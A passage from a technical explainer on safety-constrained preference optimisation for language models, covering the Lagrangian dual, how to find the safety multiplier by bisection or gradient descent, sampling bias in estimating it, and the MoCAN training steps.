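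If the margin $b$ is above $b_{\max}$, no policy satisfies the constraint. The slope of $D$ is negative for every $\lambda$, and $D$ falls without bound as $\lambda$ grows, so a numerical search keeps increasing the multiplier. At $b = b_{\max}$, the slope is negative at every finite $\lambda$ but approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows, so the best policy exists only as a limit.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses the same dual function with a cost in place of the safety score, and restricts the search to an interval $[0, \Lambda]$. The strict feasibility that the paper assumes guarantees that the minimum occurs at a finite $\lambda$, so the interval is not needed to ensure that a minimum exists, which is one of the paper's two reasons for it. The other reason is valid. The curvature has no positive lower bound over all $\lambda \ge 0$, because the variance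 shrinks as the tilted policy concentrates. If $\Lambda$ is below $\lambda^*$, the search stops at $\Lambda$ with the constraint still unmet.

Latham and Moharrami derive a safe length for the interval. Let $\tilde\pi$ be any policy with positive slack $\rho$. Then

$$D(0) \ge D(\lambda^*) \ge L(\tilde\pi, \lambda^*) = J(\tilde\pi) + \lambda^* \rho, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda^* \le \frac{D(0) - J(\tilde\pi)}{\rho}.$$

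A simple choice of $\tilde\pi$ is the policy that always gives the response with the highest safety score. The bound grows without limit as the margin approaches $b_{\max}$, because the slack goes to zero.

### A worked example

This example has a single prompt, with $\beta = 1$ and a margin of $b = 0.5$. The reference probabilities and rewards are the same as in the lock-picking example, but the two safer answers now have the same safety score.

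| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Safety score | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The reference model's average safety is $-0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0$, so the constraint requires an average of at least 0.5. The dual function is

$$D(\lambda) = \ln\big(0.5\,e^{2 - 1.5\lambda} + 0.3\,e^{1 + 0.5\lambda} + 0.2\,e^{0.5\lambda}\big).$$

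Training for reward alone corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. It gives A with probability 0.784, so the average safety is $1 - 2 \times 0.784 \approx -0.569$, computed from the unrounded probability. The slope $D'(0)$ is therefore $-1.069$, and the multiplier must be positive.

Average safety is one minus twice the probability of A, so the constraint binds when A has probability 0.25. The tilt makes the odds of A against the other two responses

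$$\frac{0.5\,e^2}{0.3\,e + 0.2}\; e^{-2\lambda} \approx 3.638\, e^{-2\lambda}.$$

Setting these odds to 1/3 gives $\lambda^* = \tfrac12 \ln(3 \times 3.638) \approx 1.195$. B and C share the remaining 0.75 in the ratio set by the reward tilt, so the optimal probabilities are 0.25, 0.602 and 0.148.

The average reward is $2 \times 0.25 + 0.602 = 1.102$ and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.202, so the primal objective is 0.901 after rounding. Substituting $\lambda^*$ into $D$ also gives 0.901. $D$ is higher at other weights: 1.550 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.916 at $\lambda = 1$ and 1.080 at $\lambda = 2$.

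Other margins need no new curve. The formula for the odds gives the multiplier for each:

| Margin $b$ | $\lambda^*$ | Probability of A | Average reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.569 or lower | 0 | 0.784 | 1.742 | 1.550 |
| 0 | 0.646 | 0.500 | 1.402 | 1.354 |
| 0.5 | 1.195 | 0.250 | 1.102 | 0.901 |
| 0.9 | 2.118 | 0.050 | 0.863 | 0.278 |
| 0.99 | 3.292 | 0.005 | 0.809 | 0.053 |
| 1 | none finite | 0 | 0.803 | 0.015 |

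Even a margin of zero, which means only that the model must be no less safe than before, requires a multiplier of 0.646. Over the last few hundredths before $b = 1$, the required multiplier keeps growing, although the objective at $b = 1$ remains finite. No policy satisfies the constraint when $b > 1$.

### Bisection

Since $D'$ never decreases, its sign at any $\lambda$ shows on which side $\lambda^*$ lies. The search starts with the slope at zero. If this is non-negative, $\lambda^* = 0$. Otherwise:

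1. Set the lower end of an interval to 0 and the upper end to the bound on $\lambda^*$ above.
2. Compute the slack of the tilted policy at the midpoint.
3. If the slack is negative, move the lower end to the midpoint. If not, move the upper end there.
4. Repeat until the interval is short enough, and return the upper end.

Each step halves the interval, so ten steps shorten it about a thousandfold. The upper end is the better one to return because its policy meets the margin. Latham and Moharrami also bound the reward such a choice gives up. For any $\lambda$ with non-negative slope,

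$$J(\pi^*) = D(\lambda^*) \le D(\lambda) = J(\pi_\lambda) + \lambda D'(\lambda),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the constrained optimum. The policy $\pi_\lambda$ therefore falls short of the optimum by at most $\lambda D'(\lambda)$, and a developer can stop as soon as this number is small enough. Bisection needs no step size and no lower limit on the curvature.

In the worked example, the policy that always answers B has slack 0.5 and objective $1 - \ln(1/0.3) = -0.204$, so $\lambda^*$ is at most 3.507. After four halvings, the interval for $\lambda^*$ runs from 1.096 to 1.315. At the upper end, the slack is 0.085 and the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most 0.111. The true shortfall is 0.106.

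*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also finds the multiplier by binary search, and applies it without training. It uses best-of-N, which draws several responses from a frozen model and returns the one with the highest combined score. On two 3-billion-parameter models, multipliers below the calibrated value violated the cost limit, while higher ones met it but reduced helpfulness. However, best-of-N doesn't sample from the tilted policy, so the duality argument alone doesn't explain why the calibrated multiplier fell at the boundary.

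### Projected gradient descent

Huang and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which extends to several constraints. Each step moves $\lambda$ against the slope and replaces any negative result by zero:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t - \alpha D'(\lambda_t)\big).$$

The outer maximum is the projection, which rules out the negative weights that constrained DPO allows.

In the example, the method starts at zero with step size $\alpha = 1$ and quickly approaches 1.195. The table compares it with bisection.

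| Step | Bisection: midpoint | Slack | Gradient descent: $\lambda$ | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.754 | 0.303 | 1.069 | −0.101 |
| 2 | 0.877 | −0.273 | 1.169 | −0.020 |
| 3 | 1.315 | 0.085 | 1.189 | −0.005 |
| 4 | 1.096 | −0.078 | 1.194 | −0.001 |

Near the minimum, each step multiplies the error by $1 - \alpha D''(\lambda^*)$. The variance of $g$ at the optimum is $4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.75$, so each step shrinks the error to about a quarter of its previous size.

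The convergence theorem of Huang and colleagues describes this in two phases. $D$ need not have much curvature far from $\lambda^*$, and there the method closes the gap in $D$ at a rate of $1/t$. Within some distance $\tau$ of $\lambda^*$ the curvature is at least $\mu/\beta$ for some positive $\mu$, and the error then shrinks by a constant factor per step. With $G^2$ in place of the paper's $G$, the number of steps that brings $\lambda$ within $\varepsilon$ of $\lambda^*$ is of order

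$$\frac{G^2}{\mu}\left(\max\left(\ln\frac{\tau}{\varepsilon},\, 0\right) + \frac{(\lambda_0 - \lambda^*)^2}{\tau^2}\right),$$

with a step size of $\beta/G^2$. Their proof uses $\beta/G$, which can fail. Multiply the safety scores and the margin in the worked example by four. The problem is unchanged except that $\lambda^*$ falls to 0.299, but $G$ is now 4 and the curvature at the minimum is 12. A step of $\beta/G = 0.25$ multiplies a small error by $1 - 0.25 \times 12 = -2$, so the iterates jump back and forth across $\lambda^*$ and move away from it. A step of $\beta/G^2 = 1/16$ restores the factor of one quarter.

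The worst-case step is often far too cautious. In an experiment by Latham and Moharrami, with $\beta = 0.3$ and a bound of 116 on the scores, the guaranteed step size is about 0.00002. They used much larger steps from a hand-made rule that their theorem doesn't cover, and they note that the real variance can be much smaller than the bound. Huang and colleagues report geometric convergence with a constant step of one, starting from $\lambda = 1$, on 1,000 prompts with 128 scored responses each. Their plots of $D$ for several margins show clear curvature around the minimum.

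A worst-case lower bound on the curvature is even less informative. If both scores stay within $\pm B$, Latham and Moharrami's argument shows that the variance under $\pi_\lambda$ is at least $e^{-2B(1+\lambda)/\beta}$ times the variance under the reference model. With $B = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$.

They avoid the need for it with a guarantee that uses only the upper limit on curvature, $M$. Start at zero with step $1/M$. The iterates then climb towards $\lambda^*$ without passing it, and the shortfall in safety, $|D'(\lambda_t)|$, shrinks at every step. After $T$ steps, the next iterate $\lambda_{T+1}$ is the sum of $T+1$ increments, each at least $|D'(\lambda_T)|/M$, and this sum is at most $\lambda^*$. So

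$$|D'(\lambda_T)| \le \frac{M \lambda^*}{T + 1}.$$

The bound applies to the last iterate, which the usual guarantees for alternating methods don't cover. The closed form makes this possible because each update to $\lambda$ uses the exact best policy, so there is no second variable for $\lambda$ to oscillate around. The bound assumes exact averages, but the slope is an estimate when computed from samples. The iterates also approach from the unsafe side, so a developer who needs to meet the margin exactly has to finish with a slightly larger $\lambda$.

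### Several constraints

With $m$ safety scores $g_1, \dots, g_m$ and a margin for each, there is one multiplier per constraint:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r + \sum_j \lambda_j h_j}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

With five constraints, the dual problem still has only five variables, whatever the size of the language model. The $j$-th component of the gradient is the slack in constraint $j$ under the tilted policy. The matrix of second derivatives is the prompt-averaged covariance of the safety scores divided by $\beta$, so $D$ remains convex. Strict feasibility now requires a single policy that exceeds all the margins. Two margins can each be attainable while no policy attains both, for instance when every response that protects privacy scores badly on a second measure.

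If $\tilde\pi$ is such a policy, with slack $\rho_j$ in constraint $j$, Latham and Moharrami's bound becomes $\sum_j \rho_j \lambda_j^* \le D(0) - J(\tilde\pi)$. Projected gradient descent still works, but bisection doesn't, because there is no longer a single slope whose sign gives the search direction. Raising the weight on one score can lower the average of another, so the optimal value of each multiplier depends on the others.

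The variance condition of Huang and colleagues now matters for the uniqueness of the optimal multipliers. It fails when some weighted combination of the safety scores depends only on the prompt. The simplest case is a duplicated constraint, with $g_1 = g_2$ and the same margin, where only the sum $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ affects $D$. Any split of the optimal total is then optimal, and every split gives the same policy, so the ambiguity is harmless.

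### Other divergences

An $f$-divergence replaces the KL penalty with the average, over the reference model's responses, of $f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. The KL divergence has $f(t) = t \ln t$. Huang and colleagues derive the general dual function,

$$D_f(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \min_{a} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[f^*\left(\frac{r + \lambda h}{\beta} - a\right) + a\right], \qquad f^*(s) = \max_{t \ge 0}\,\{st - f(t)\}.$$

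Here $a$ is a number, different for each prompt, that makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. KL has a formula for $a$, but for divergences that don't, a solver has to find it again for every prompt each time $\lambda$ changes. The outer problem is still convex with one variable.

Some of the properties above depend on KL, and Pearson's divergence, $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, illustrates this. Latham and Moharrami give its optimal policy, which multiplies each reference probability by

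$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + \frac{r + \lambda g - a}{2\beta}\right),$$

where $a$ is now in the units of the scores. In the worked example, the multiplier becomes 1.7 and the probabilities 0.25, 0.51 and 0.24. From $\lambda = 2.7$ upwards the factor for A is zero, so the policy drops the unsafe response altogether, which no finite tilt can do under KL. Beyond that point the variance of $g$ is zero and $D_f$ is a straight line. With a margin of exactly 1, every $\lambda \ge 2.7$ is optimal, whereas under KL no finite $\lambda$ is. Latham and Moharrami warn that the strong convexity they prove for KL doesn't carry over for this reason.

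### The worst-off group

Huang and colleagues also suggest using the dual for a fairness problem that an earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, addresses. Each group of users has its own reward, $r_1, \dots, r_k$, and the aim is to maximise the lowest of the groups' average rewards, minus the KL penalty. The lowest of several numbers equals their lowest weighted average, so the problem has the same form as before, with non-negative weights $w_u$ that sum to one in place of the multipliers. The dual function is $D(w) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp(\sum_u w_u r_u/\beta)]$.

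Their remark that the best weights always put everything on a single reward is false. If it were true, one could compute $D$ for each group's reward separately, take the lowest, and train on that reward alone. As a counterexample, suppose a prompt has two responses that the reference model gives equally often, with $\beta = 1$. The first group's rewards for the two responses are $(1, 0)$ and the second group's are $(0, 1)$. Putting all the weight on either reward gives $D = \ln\frac{e + 1}{2} \approx 0.620$, while equal weights give both responses a score of 0.5 and the lower value $D = 0.5$.

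The best policy is the reference model, which gives each group an average reward of 0.5. Training on the first group's reward would raise the probability of the first response to 0.731. The second group's average reward would fall to 0.269, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.111 would leave an objective of 0.158.

The mistake probably comes from the order of the two optimisations. For a fixed policy, the lowest weighted average is the lowest single reward. But when the policy changes with the weights, $D$ is a convex function of them and can have its minimum in the interior. A single reward $r_u$ is the solution only if group $u$ is still the worst off under the policy trained for $r_u$ alone. In general, one has to minimise $D$ over all the weights, which is still a small convex problem.

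The groups' rewards also need a common zero point here. Adding a constant to one group's reward changes which group counts as worst off, and pairwise labels cannot determine that constant.

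## Estimating the multiplier from samples of the reference model

The dual function and its slope are averages over every response the reference model could give, so nobody can compute them exactly. A developer can estimate them by sampling responses from the model, scoring each one, and averaging over the sample.

### The estimator

Huang and colleagues estimate the slope as follows.

1. Take $K$ prompts and draw $I$ responses to each from the reference model.
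2. Score every response once with the reward model and once with the safety model, and store the scores $r_{ki}$ and $g_{ki}$.
3. Average all the safety scores. This average, $\bar g$, estimates $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]$.
4. For the current $\lambda$, give each response a weight within its own prompt:

$$w_{ki}(\lambda) = \frac{\exp\big((r_{ki} + \lambda g_{ki})/\beta\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{I} \exp\big((r_{kj} + \lambda g_{kj})/\beta\big)}.$$

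5. Average the weighted safety scores over prompts, then subtract $\bar g$ and the margin:

$$\hat D'(\lambda) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{I} w_{ki}(\lambda)\, g_{ki} - \bar g - b.$$

6. Take a step of projected gradient descent with this slope and return to step 4.

The weights are a softmax, the function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. They play the part of the tilted policy, restricted to the $I$ responses drawn for each prompt. Here is an invented prompt with four sampled responses and $\lambda = 1$:

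| Response | Reward | Safety score | Weight at $\beta = 1$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.157 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.427 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.157 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.259 | 0.007 |

The plain average of the safety scores is 0.25. The weighted average is 0.43 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$.

The estimated slope is the exact slope of an estimated dual function, $\hat D$, which replaces each inner expectation with a mean over the $I$ samples. Once the sample is fixed, $\hat D$ is a deterministic convex function of $\lambda$. Bisection and gradient descent can both find its minimiser, $\hat\lambda$, to any precision, so the remaining error is the distance between $\hat\lambda$ and $\lambda^*$.

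The stored scores don't depend on $\beta$ or $b$, which enter only in steps 4 and 5. As Huang and colleagues point out, developers can therefore reuse one set of scores for many settings. For example, comparing twenty margins and five values of $\beta$ takes a hundred small searches on the same scores. Their set has 1,000 prompts with 128 scored responses each. Developers need new data only if the reference model, score model or prompt distribution changes. However, the estimates are less accurate when $\beta$ is small.

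### The direction of the bias

The estimate of the dual function is too low on average. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $\ln \hat Z$ over repeated samples is at most $\ln Z$, where $\hat Z$ is the sample mean of the exponentials. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives the size of the error when $I$ is large:

$$D(\lambda) - \mathbb{E}[\hat D(\lambda)] \approx \frac{\beta}{2I}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\chi^2(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

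The $\chi^2$-divergence is the variance of the ratio $\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference model's responses. The number of prompts doesn't appear in the formula. More prompts make $\hat D$ less noisy, but it converges to the wrong curve unless $I$ also grows.

The estimated multiplier is wrong because the error in the estimated curve changes with $\lambda$; a constant error would not move the minimiser. Where the divergence grows with $\lambda$, as it usually does at strict margins, the estimated curve falls further below the true one as $\lambda$ increases. Its slope is then too small, so the search continues past $\lambda^*$.

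At loose margins the error in $\hat\lambda$ can change sign. In the worked example with responses A, B and C, the $\chi^2$-divergence is 0.34 at $\lambda = 0$, because the reward tilt has shifted the policy towards the unsafe answer. It falls to 0.09 at $\lambda = 0.646$, where the safety weight has reversed much of that shift, then rises to 0.44 at $\lambda^* = 1.195$. Where the divergence falls as $\lambda$ increases, the sample makes the tilted policy look safer than it is, and $\hat\lambda$ is too small. The errors are tiny in this example, with the dual function off by about 0.002 at $\lambda^*$ for $\beta = 1$ and 128 responses.

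### Saturation at small $\beta$

Huang and colleagues set $\beta = 0.1$ when they train with reward and safety scores, so a response that scores one point higher than another in $r + \lambda g$ gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times its weight. Unless the top scores for a prompt are nearly tied, one response gets almost all the weight. The estimated safety of the tilted policy is then approximately the safety score of whichever of a prompt's 128 sampled responses has the highest $r + \lambda g$, averaged over prompts.

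The consequences can be worked out without any of the paper's data, and the calculation below is not one that Huang and colleagues make. The KL divergence of the weights from a uniform distribution on the sample is

$$\sum_i w_i \ln(I w_i) = \ln I + \sum_i w_i \ln w_i \le \ln I,$$

since the last sum is never positive. With 128 responses the limit is 4.85 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The true tilted policy has no such limit, so when it lies further than that from the reference model, the weighted sample cannot follow it.

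To see what this does to the multiplier, suppose that the rewards and safety scores of the reference model's responses to every prompt are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Tilting shifts the average safety by $\lambda/\beta$, so $\lambda^* = b\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is 0.1 for a margin of one and 0.2 for a margin of two. In the sample, the weights depend only on $s = r + \lambda g$, and the average safety score among responses with a given $s$ is $\lambda s/(1 + \lambda^2)$. The weighted average of $s$ cannot exceed the largest $s$ drawn, which is $M_I\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2}$ on average, where $M_I$ is the expected maximum of $I$ standard normal draws. With many prompts, then, the estimated safety gain is at most $M_I \lambda/\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2}$, and the search can stop no earlier than

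$$\hat\lambda \ge \frac{b}{\sqrt{M_I^2 - b^2}}.$$

| Responses per prompt | $M_I$ | Smallest possible $\hat\lambda$, margin 1 | Smallest possible $\hat\lambda$, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.63 | no solution |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 1.32 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 0.42 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Exact value | | 0.10 | 0.20 |

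With 128 responses, the multiplier is at least four times too large for the looser margin and six times too large for the stricter one. With 20 responses, the stricter margin looks unattainable, although the tilted policy meets it easily. The normal distribution overstates the gap because, unlike bounded score models, it includes responses ten standard deviations above the average reward. But the direction of the error and its slow decline with $I$ don't depend on such extreme responses.

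The highest margin attainable on a sample is the best safety score drawn for each prompt, averaged over prompts, minus $\bar g$. The true limit, $b_{\max}$, is higher whenever the reference model can give a safer response than any in the sample. For a margin between the two limits, $\hat\lambda$ diverges to infinity although $\lambda^*$ is finite.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* appears to contain an example of this. The paper calibrates the multiplier on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the multiplier rose from 0.605 to 1.662 to 17.373 as the required average safety score rose from 4.00 to 4.25 to 4.50, and the search failed at 5.00. The paper attributes the failure to the limits of the base model. But 20 responses per prompt can only show that the best of 20 falls short. That matters for a method that picks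 the best of 20, but it doesn't establish what the tilted policy could reach.

### The 2024 sample-size experiment

Huang and colleagues tested how much data the estimate needs by computing $\hat\lambda$ for several margins while varying either the number of prompts or the number of responses per prompt. With 128 responses per prompt, $\hat\lambda$ stabilized once there were around 600 prompts, for reasonably large margins. With 1,000 prompts and fewer than about 100 responses each, $\hat\lambda$ was too large, particularly for strict margins. They advise developers to worry more about the number of responses per prompt than the number of prompts.

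Both results fit the analysis of the bias. Adding prompts reduces noise, but little noise remains after a few hundred. The bias pushes $\hat\lambda$ upwards and grows with the margin, and adding responses reduces it. In the normal example, increasing the responses from 50 to 128 lowers the bound on $\hat\lambda$ from 1.94 to 1.21 at the stricter margin, but only from 0.50 to 0.42 at the looser one.

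The claim that about 100 responses are enough is harder to accept. Huang and colleagues judge the small-sample values against a "ground-truth counterpart", but the dataset they describe stops at 128 responses. Going from 100 to 128 raises $\ln I$ by only about 0.25, so a curve that declines with the logarithm of the sample size will look flat over that range. The bound in the normal example falls by 0.11 between 100 and 128 responses, and by another 0.43 between 128 and 1,000. A plateau at the right edge of the plot is therefore weak evidence that the estimate has converged.

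The sampling method may add to the problem. The paper's text generation settings include top-p sampling at 0.9, which drops the least likely tokens at each step, up to a tenth of the total probability. If the scored responses were generated with these settings, they are samples from a truncated version of the reference model that leaves out many rare responses.

A multiplier that is too large at least errs on the side of safety, though it makes the model somewhat less helpful. Huang and colleagues also found that their trained models nearly achieved the safety gains the estimator predicted. That agreement can't confirm that $\hat\lambda$ is near $\lambda^*$, because a trained network may not fully reach the tilted policy.

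### How many responses the tilted policy needs

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from weighted samples of another. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that about $e^L$ samples are necessary and sufficient, where $L$ is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution, here $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for one prompt. This holds if the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ doesn't vary much across responses drawn from $\pi_\lambda$. If it typically varies by $s$, the result gives the required number of samples only to within a factor of about $e^{s}$ either way.

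Their second theorem covers weights known only up to a constant, as in the softmax case, and shows how the estimate fails. Suppose the sample has $e^{L-t}$ responses, and consider the property that the tilt favours a response noticeably less than it favours a typical response from the target. With probability at least $1 - e^{-t/2}$, the weighted sample gives this property an estimated frequency of 100%, however rare it is among the target's responses. This happens because a sample that is too small contains no typical responses from the target, so the largest weights go to the atypical responses that the tilt favours most.

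The theorem's lower bound on the number of samples is for the worst quantity one might want to average, and the average safety score may need fewer. Still, with 128 samples, or about $e^{4.85}$, the theorem guarantees accuracy only on prompts where the tilted policy is somewhat less than 4.85 nats from the reference model. In the normal example with a margin of two, the divergence is 52 nats, so the guarantee would require somewhat more than $e^{52}$, or about $4 \times 10^{22}$, samples.

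Two papers refine the threshold. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes the gap between the necessary and sufficient sample sizes with a single condition. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) observes that, above the threshold, Chatterjee and Diaconis's error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples. It also compares the KL criterion with the older one based on the $\chi^2$-divergence. The $\chi^2$-divergence is at least $e^L - 1$ and can be vastly larger, because squaring the weights lets a few rare, huge ones dominate. The approximate formula for the bias of $\hat D$ depends on the $\chi^2$-divergence, so it needs even more responses before it applies.

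A better estimator than the softmax would not remove the difficulty. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove that no method can use $N$ samples from a distribution $q$ to guarantee that $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ exceeds $\ln N$, if the guarantee must hold for every $q$, even when $p$ is known exactly. Their proof compares $q$ with a mixture that draws from $p$ with probability $1/N$ and from $q$ otherwise. The divergence of $p$ from the mixture is at most $\ln N$, but with probability at least 1/4 all $N$ draws from the mixture come from $q$, and the sample is then indistinguishable from one drawn from $q$ alone.

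The same argument applies to the log of an average exponential. If some response has the highest possible score $s_{\max}$ and probability $1/128$, it alone makes $\beta \ln Z$ at least $s_{\max} - \beta \ln 128$, which is within half a point of the maximum at $\beta = 0.1$. A sample of 128 responses misses it about 37% of the time, and the estimate can then be too low by nearly the whole range of the scores. Using many prompts helps somewhat. If most prompts have such a response, it will turn up for about 63% of them, and the developer will at least know that such responses exist.

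The finite-sample guarantee in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* bounds the error in the slope with separate terms for sampling prompts and sampling responses. With both scores and the search interval for $\lambda$ bounded by one, the prompt term is 0.21 at 2,000 prompts and 95% confidence, which is small enough to be informative. The response term contains the factor $\tfrac12 e^{4(R + \Lambda C)/\beta}$, where $R$ and $C$ bound the reward and the cost and $\Lambda$ is the end of the search interval. With 20 responses, this term is about $6 \times 10^{33}$ at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 345 at $\beta = 1$. Neither value is informative, since the slope never exceeds 2 under the same assumptions. The actual error will be far smaller because the proof uses worst-case scores, but the theorem can't be used to choose $I$.

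### Remedies

**A larger $\beta$** is the most effective remedy, since the exponent contains $1/\beta$. In the normal example with a margin of two, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the divergence from 52 nats to 2.5, so the estimate needs about $e^{2.5} \approx 12$ responses. But the developer must then also train with the larger $\beta$, because the multiplier depends on it. The exact $\lambda^*$ is 2 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.2 at $\beta = 0.1$, and using $\lambda = 2$ to train at $\beta = 0.1$ would give a safety gain of 20 instead of the required 2. A larger $\beta$ also limits how helpful the trained model can become.

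Sampling more responses per prompt raises the limit $\ln I$ slowly. Cutting the prompts from 1,000 to 600 while keeping the total number of responses fixed gives 213 responses per prompt and raises the limit from 4.85 to 5.36. Adding one nat takes 2.7 times as many responses per prompt.

**A closer sampling distribution** can help more than a bigger sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest choosing it to minimise the KL divergence. Huang and colleagues derive a suitable form of the dual for the version of their method that uses preference labels. It replaces the reference model with a model trained for reward alone:

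$$D(\lambda) = D(0) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The samples already include the reward tilt, so the weights only need to add the safety tilt. In the normal example, the divergence drops from 52 nats to 2. But if reward and safety have a correlation of −0.5, $\lambda^*$ rises to 0.7 and the divergence is still 24.5 nats, because training for reward has moved the model away from the safe responses.

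The second case is probably more realistic. The divergence of $\pi_\lambda$ from $\pi_0$ is $\frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^{\lambda} u\, G'(u)\, du$, where $G(u)$ is the average safety of $\pi_u$. Huang and colleagues predict a gain of −1.42 over the reference model at $\lambda = 0.10$ and 2.82 at $\lambda = 0.75$. Taken at face value, these predictions imply a divergence above 13 nats at $\lambda = 0.75$, which would require several hundred thousand responses per prompt even when sampling from $\pi_0$. This approach also requires an extra training run for each $\beta$, and the trained model only approximates $\pi_0$.

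*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes the choice in general terms as one between drawing more samples and reducing the divergence by tempering. Tempering passes through a series of intermediate distributions, each close to the last. With language models, drawing new text from an intermediate distribution normally means training a model to produce it, which brings back the repeated training the dual method was meant to avoid.

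The effective sample size shows whether the weights have collapsed. For one prompt it is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which equals $I$ when the weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight. In the four-response example it is 3.3 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.01 at $\beta = 0.1$. Computing it at $\hat\lambda$ takes almost no extra computation, and if it is close to 1 for most prompts, the estimate is essentially a best-of-$I$ average. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend a related check: average the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accept the sample size when this average falls below a threshold such as 0.01.

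They prefer it to the usual method of estimating the variance from the same samples, which can make an estimate look converged long before it is. In their example, the target is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the samples come from a fair coin. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the threshold is about 3,700 draws. The estimated standard deviation was fairly small at every sample size from 1 to a million, including sizes where the estimate was badly wrong.

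Neither check can detect a response that is missing from the sample. The following example adapts one from Chatterjee and Diaconis. Suppose the reference model refuses a request once in 10,000 times, all its other answers score the same, and the refusal scores one point higher in $r + \lambda g$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the tilted policy refuses 69% of the time. But a sample of 128 responses has a 98.7% chance of containing no refusal, in which case all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 128, the maximum. So although a low effective sample size is a reason to distrust $\hat\lambda$, a high one offers limited reassurance.

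Held-out prompts test whether the multiplier carries over to prompts that weren't used to choose it. If the developer draws the same number of responses for each new prompt, the check inherits the same bias and will pass when it shouldn't. It is more useful to draw far more responses for a few prompts. Fifty prompts with 2,560 responses each use the same total of 128,000 responses as the original estimate, and comparing $\hat\lambda$ on the full set with its value on subsets of 128 responses per prompt shows how much it still changes with the number of responses.

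Resampling the prompts has the same weakness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* draws 10,000 bootstrap samples of the calibration set, recomputes the multiplier for each in about two minutes overall, and uses the 97.5th percentile to allow for a mismatch between calibration and deployment prompts. The spread of these values reflects which prompts were in the set, but not which responses were missing. At strict margins, where the estimate is already too high, using the percentile raises it further. At loose margins, where the estimate can be too low, it gives some protection.

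## From the multiplier to a model when reward and safety scores exist

Given a reward model and a safety model, MoCAN uses $\lambda^*$ to train a language model in a single round of preference optimization. The same multiplier can also steer a model without retraining.

### MoCAN step by step

The inputs are the reference model, a set of prompts, the two score models, $\beta$ and the margin $b$. Huang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reproduction of the Alpaca model as the reference. They took the reward and cost models from Dai and colleagues and flipped the sign of the cost. The algorithm runs as follows:

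1. Draw responses to the prompts from the reference model and score each one with both models.
2. Average the safety scores to estimate $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]$.
3. Minimise the estimated dual function over $\lambda \ge 0$ to get $\lambda^*$.
4. Take pairs of responses to the same prompt and compute the combined score $s = r + \lambda^* g$ for each response.
5. Label each pair at random. Response $y_1$ wins with probability $\sigma\big(s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_0)\big)$, and otherwise $y_0$ wins.
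6. Train the network on the labelled pairs with the DPO loss.

The margin plays no part after step 3. Its whole effect on the trained model passes through $\lambda^*$.

The implicit score of the network being trained is $u_\theta(x,y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The DPO loss in step 6 is the average of $-\ln \sigma\big(u_\theta(x, y_+) - u_\theta(x, y_-)\big)$, where $y_+$ is the winner of the random draw. Implementers should use the loss from the paper's algorithm box, because the version in the main text has $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)$ in both denominators. The reference model therefore cancels, and training with that loss would push the policy toward one proportional to $e^{s/\beta}$, with nothing holding it near the reference model.

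### Why the fit recovers the tilted policy

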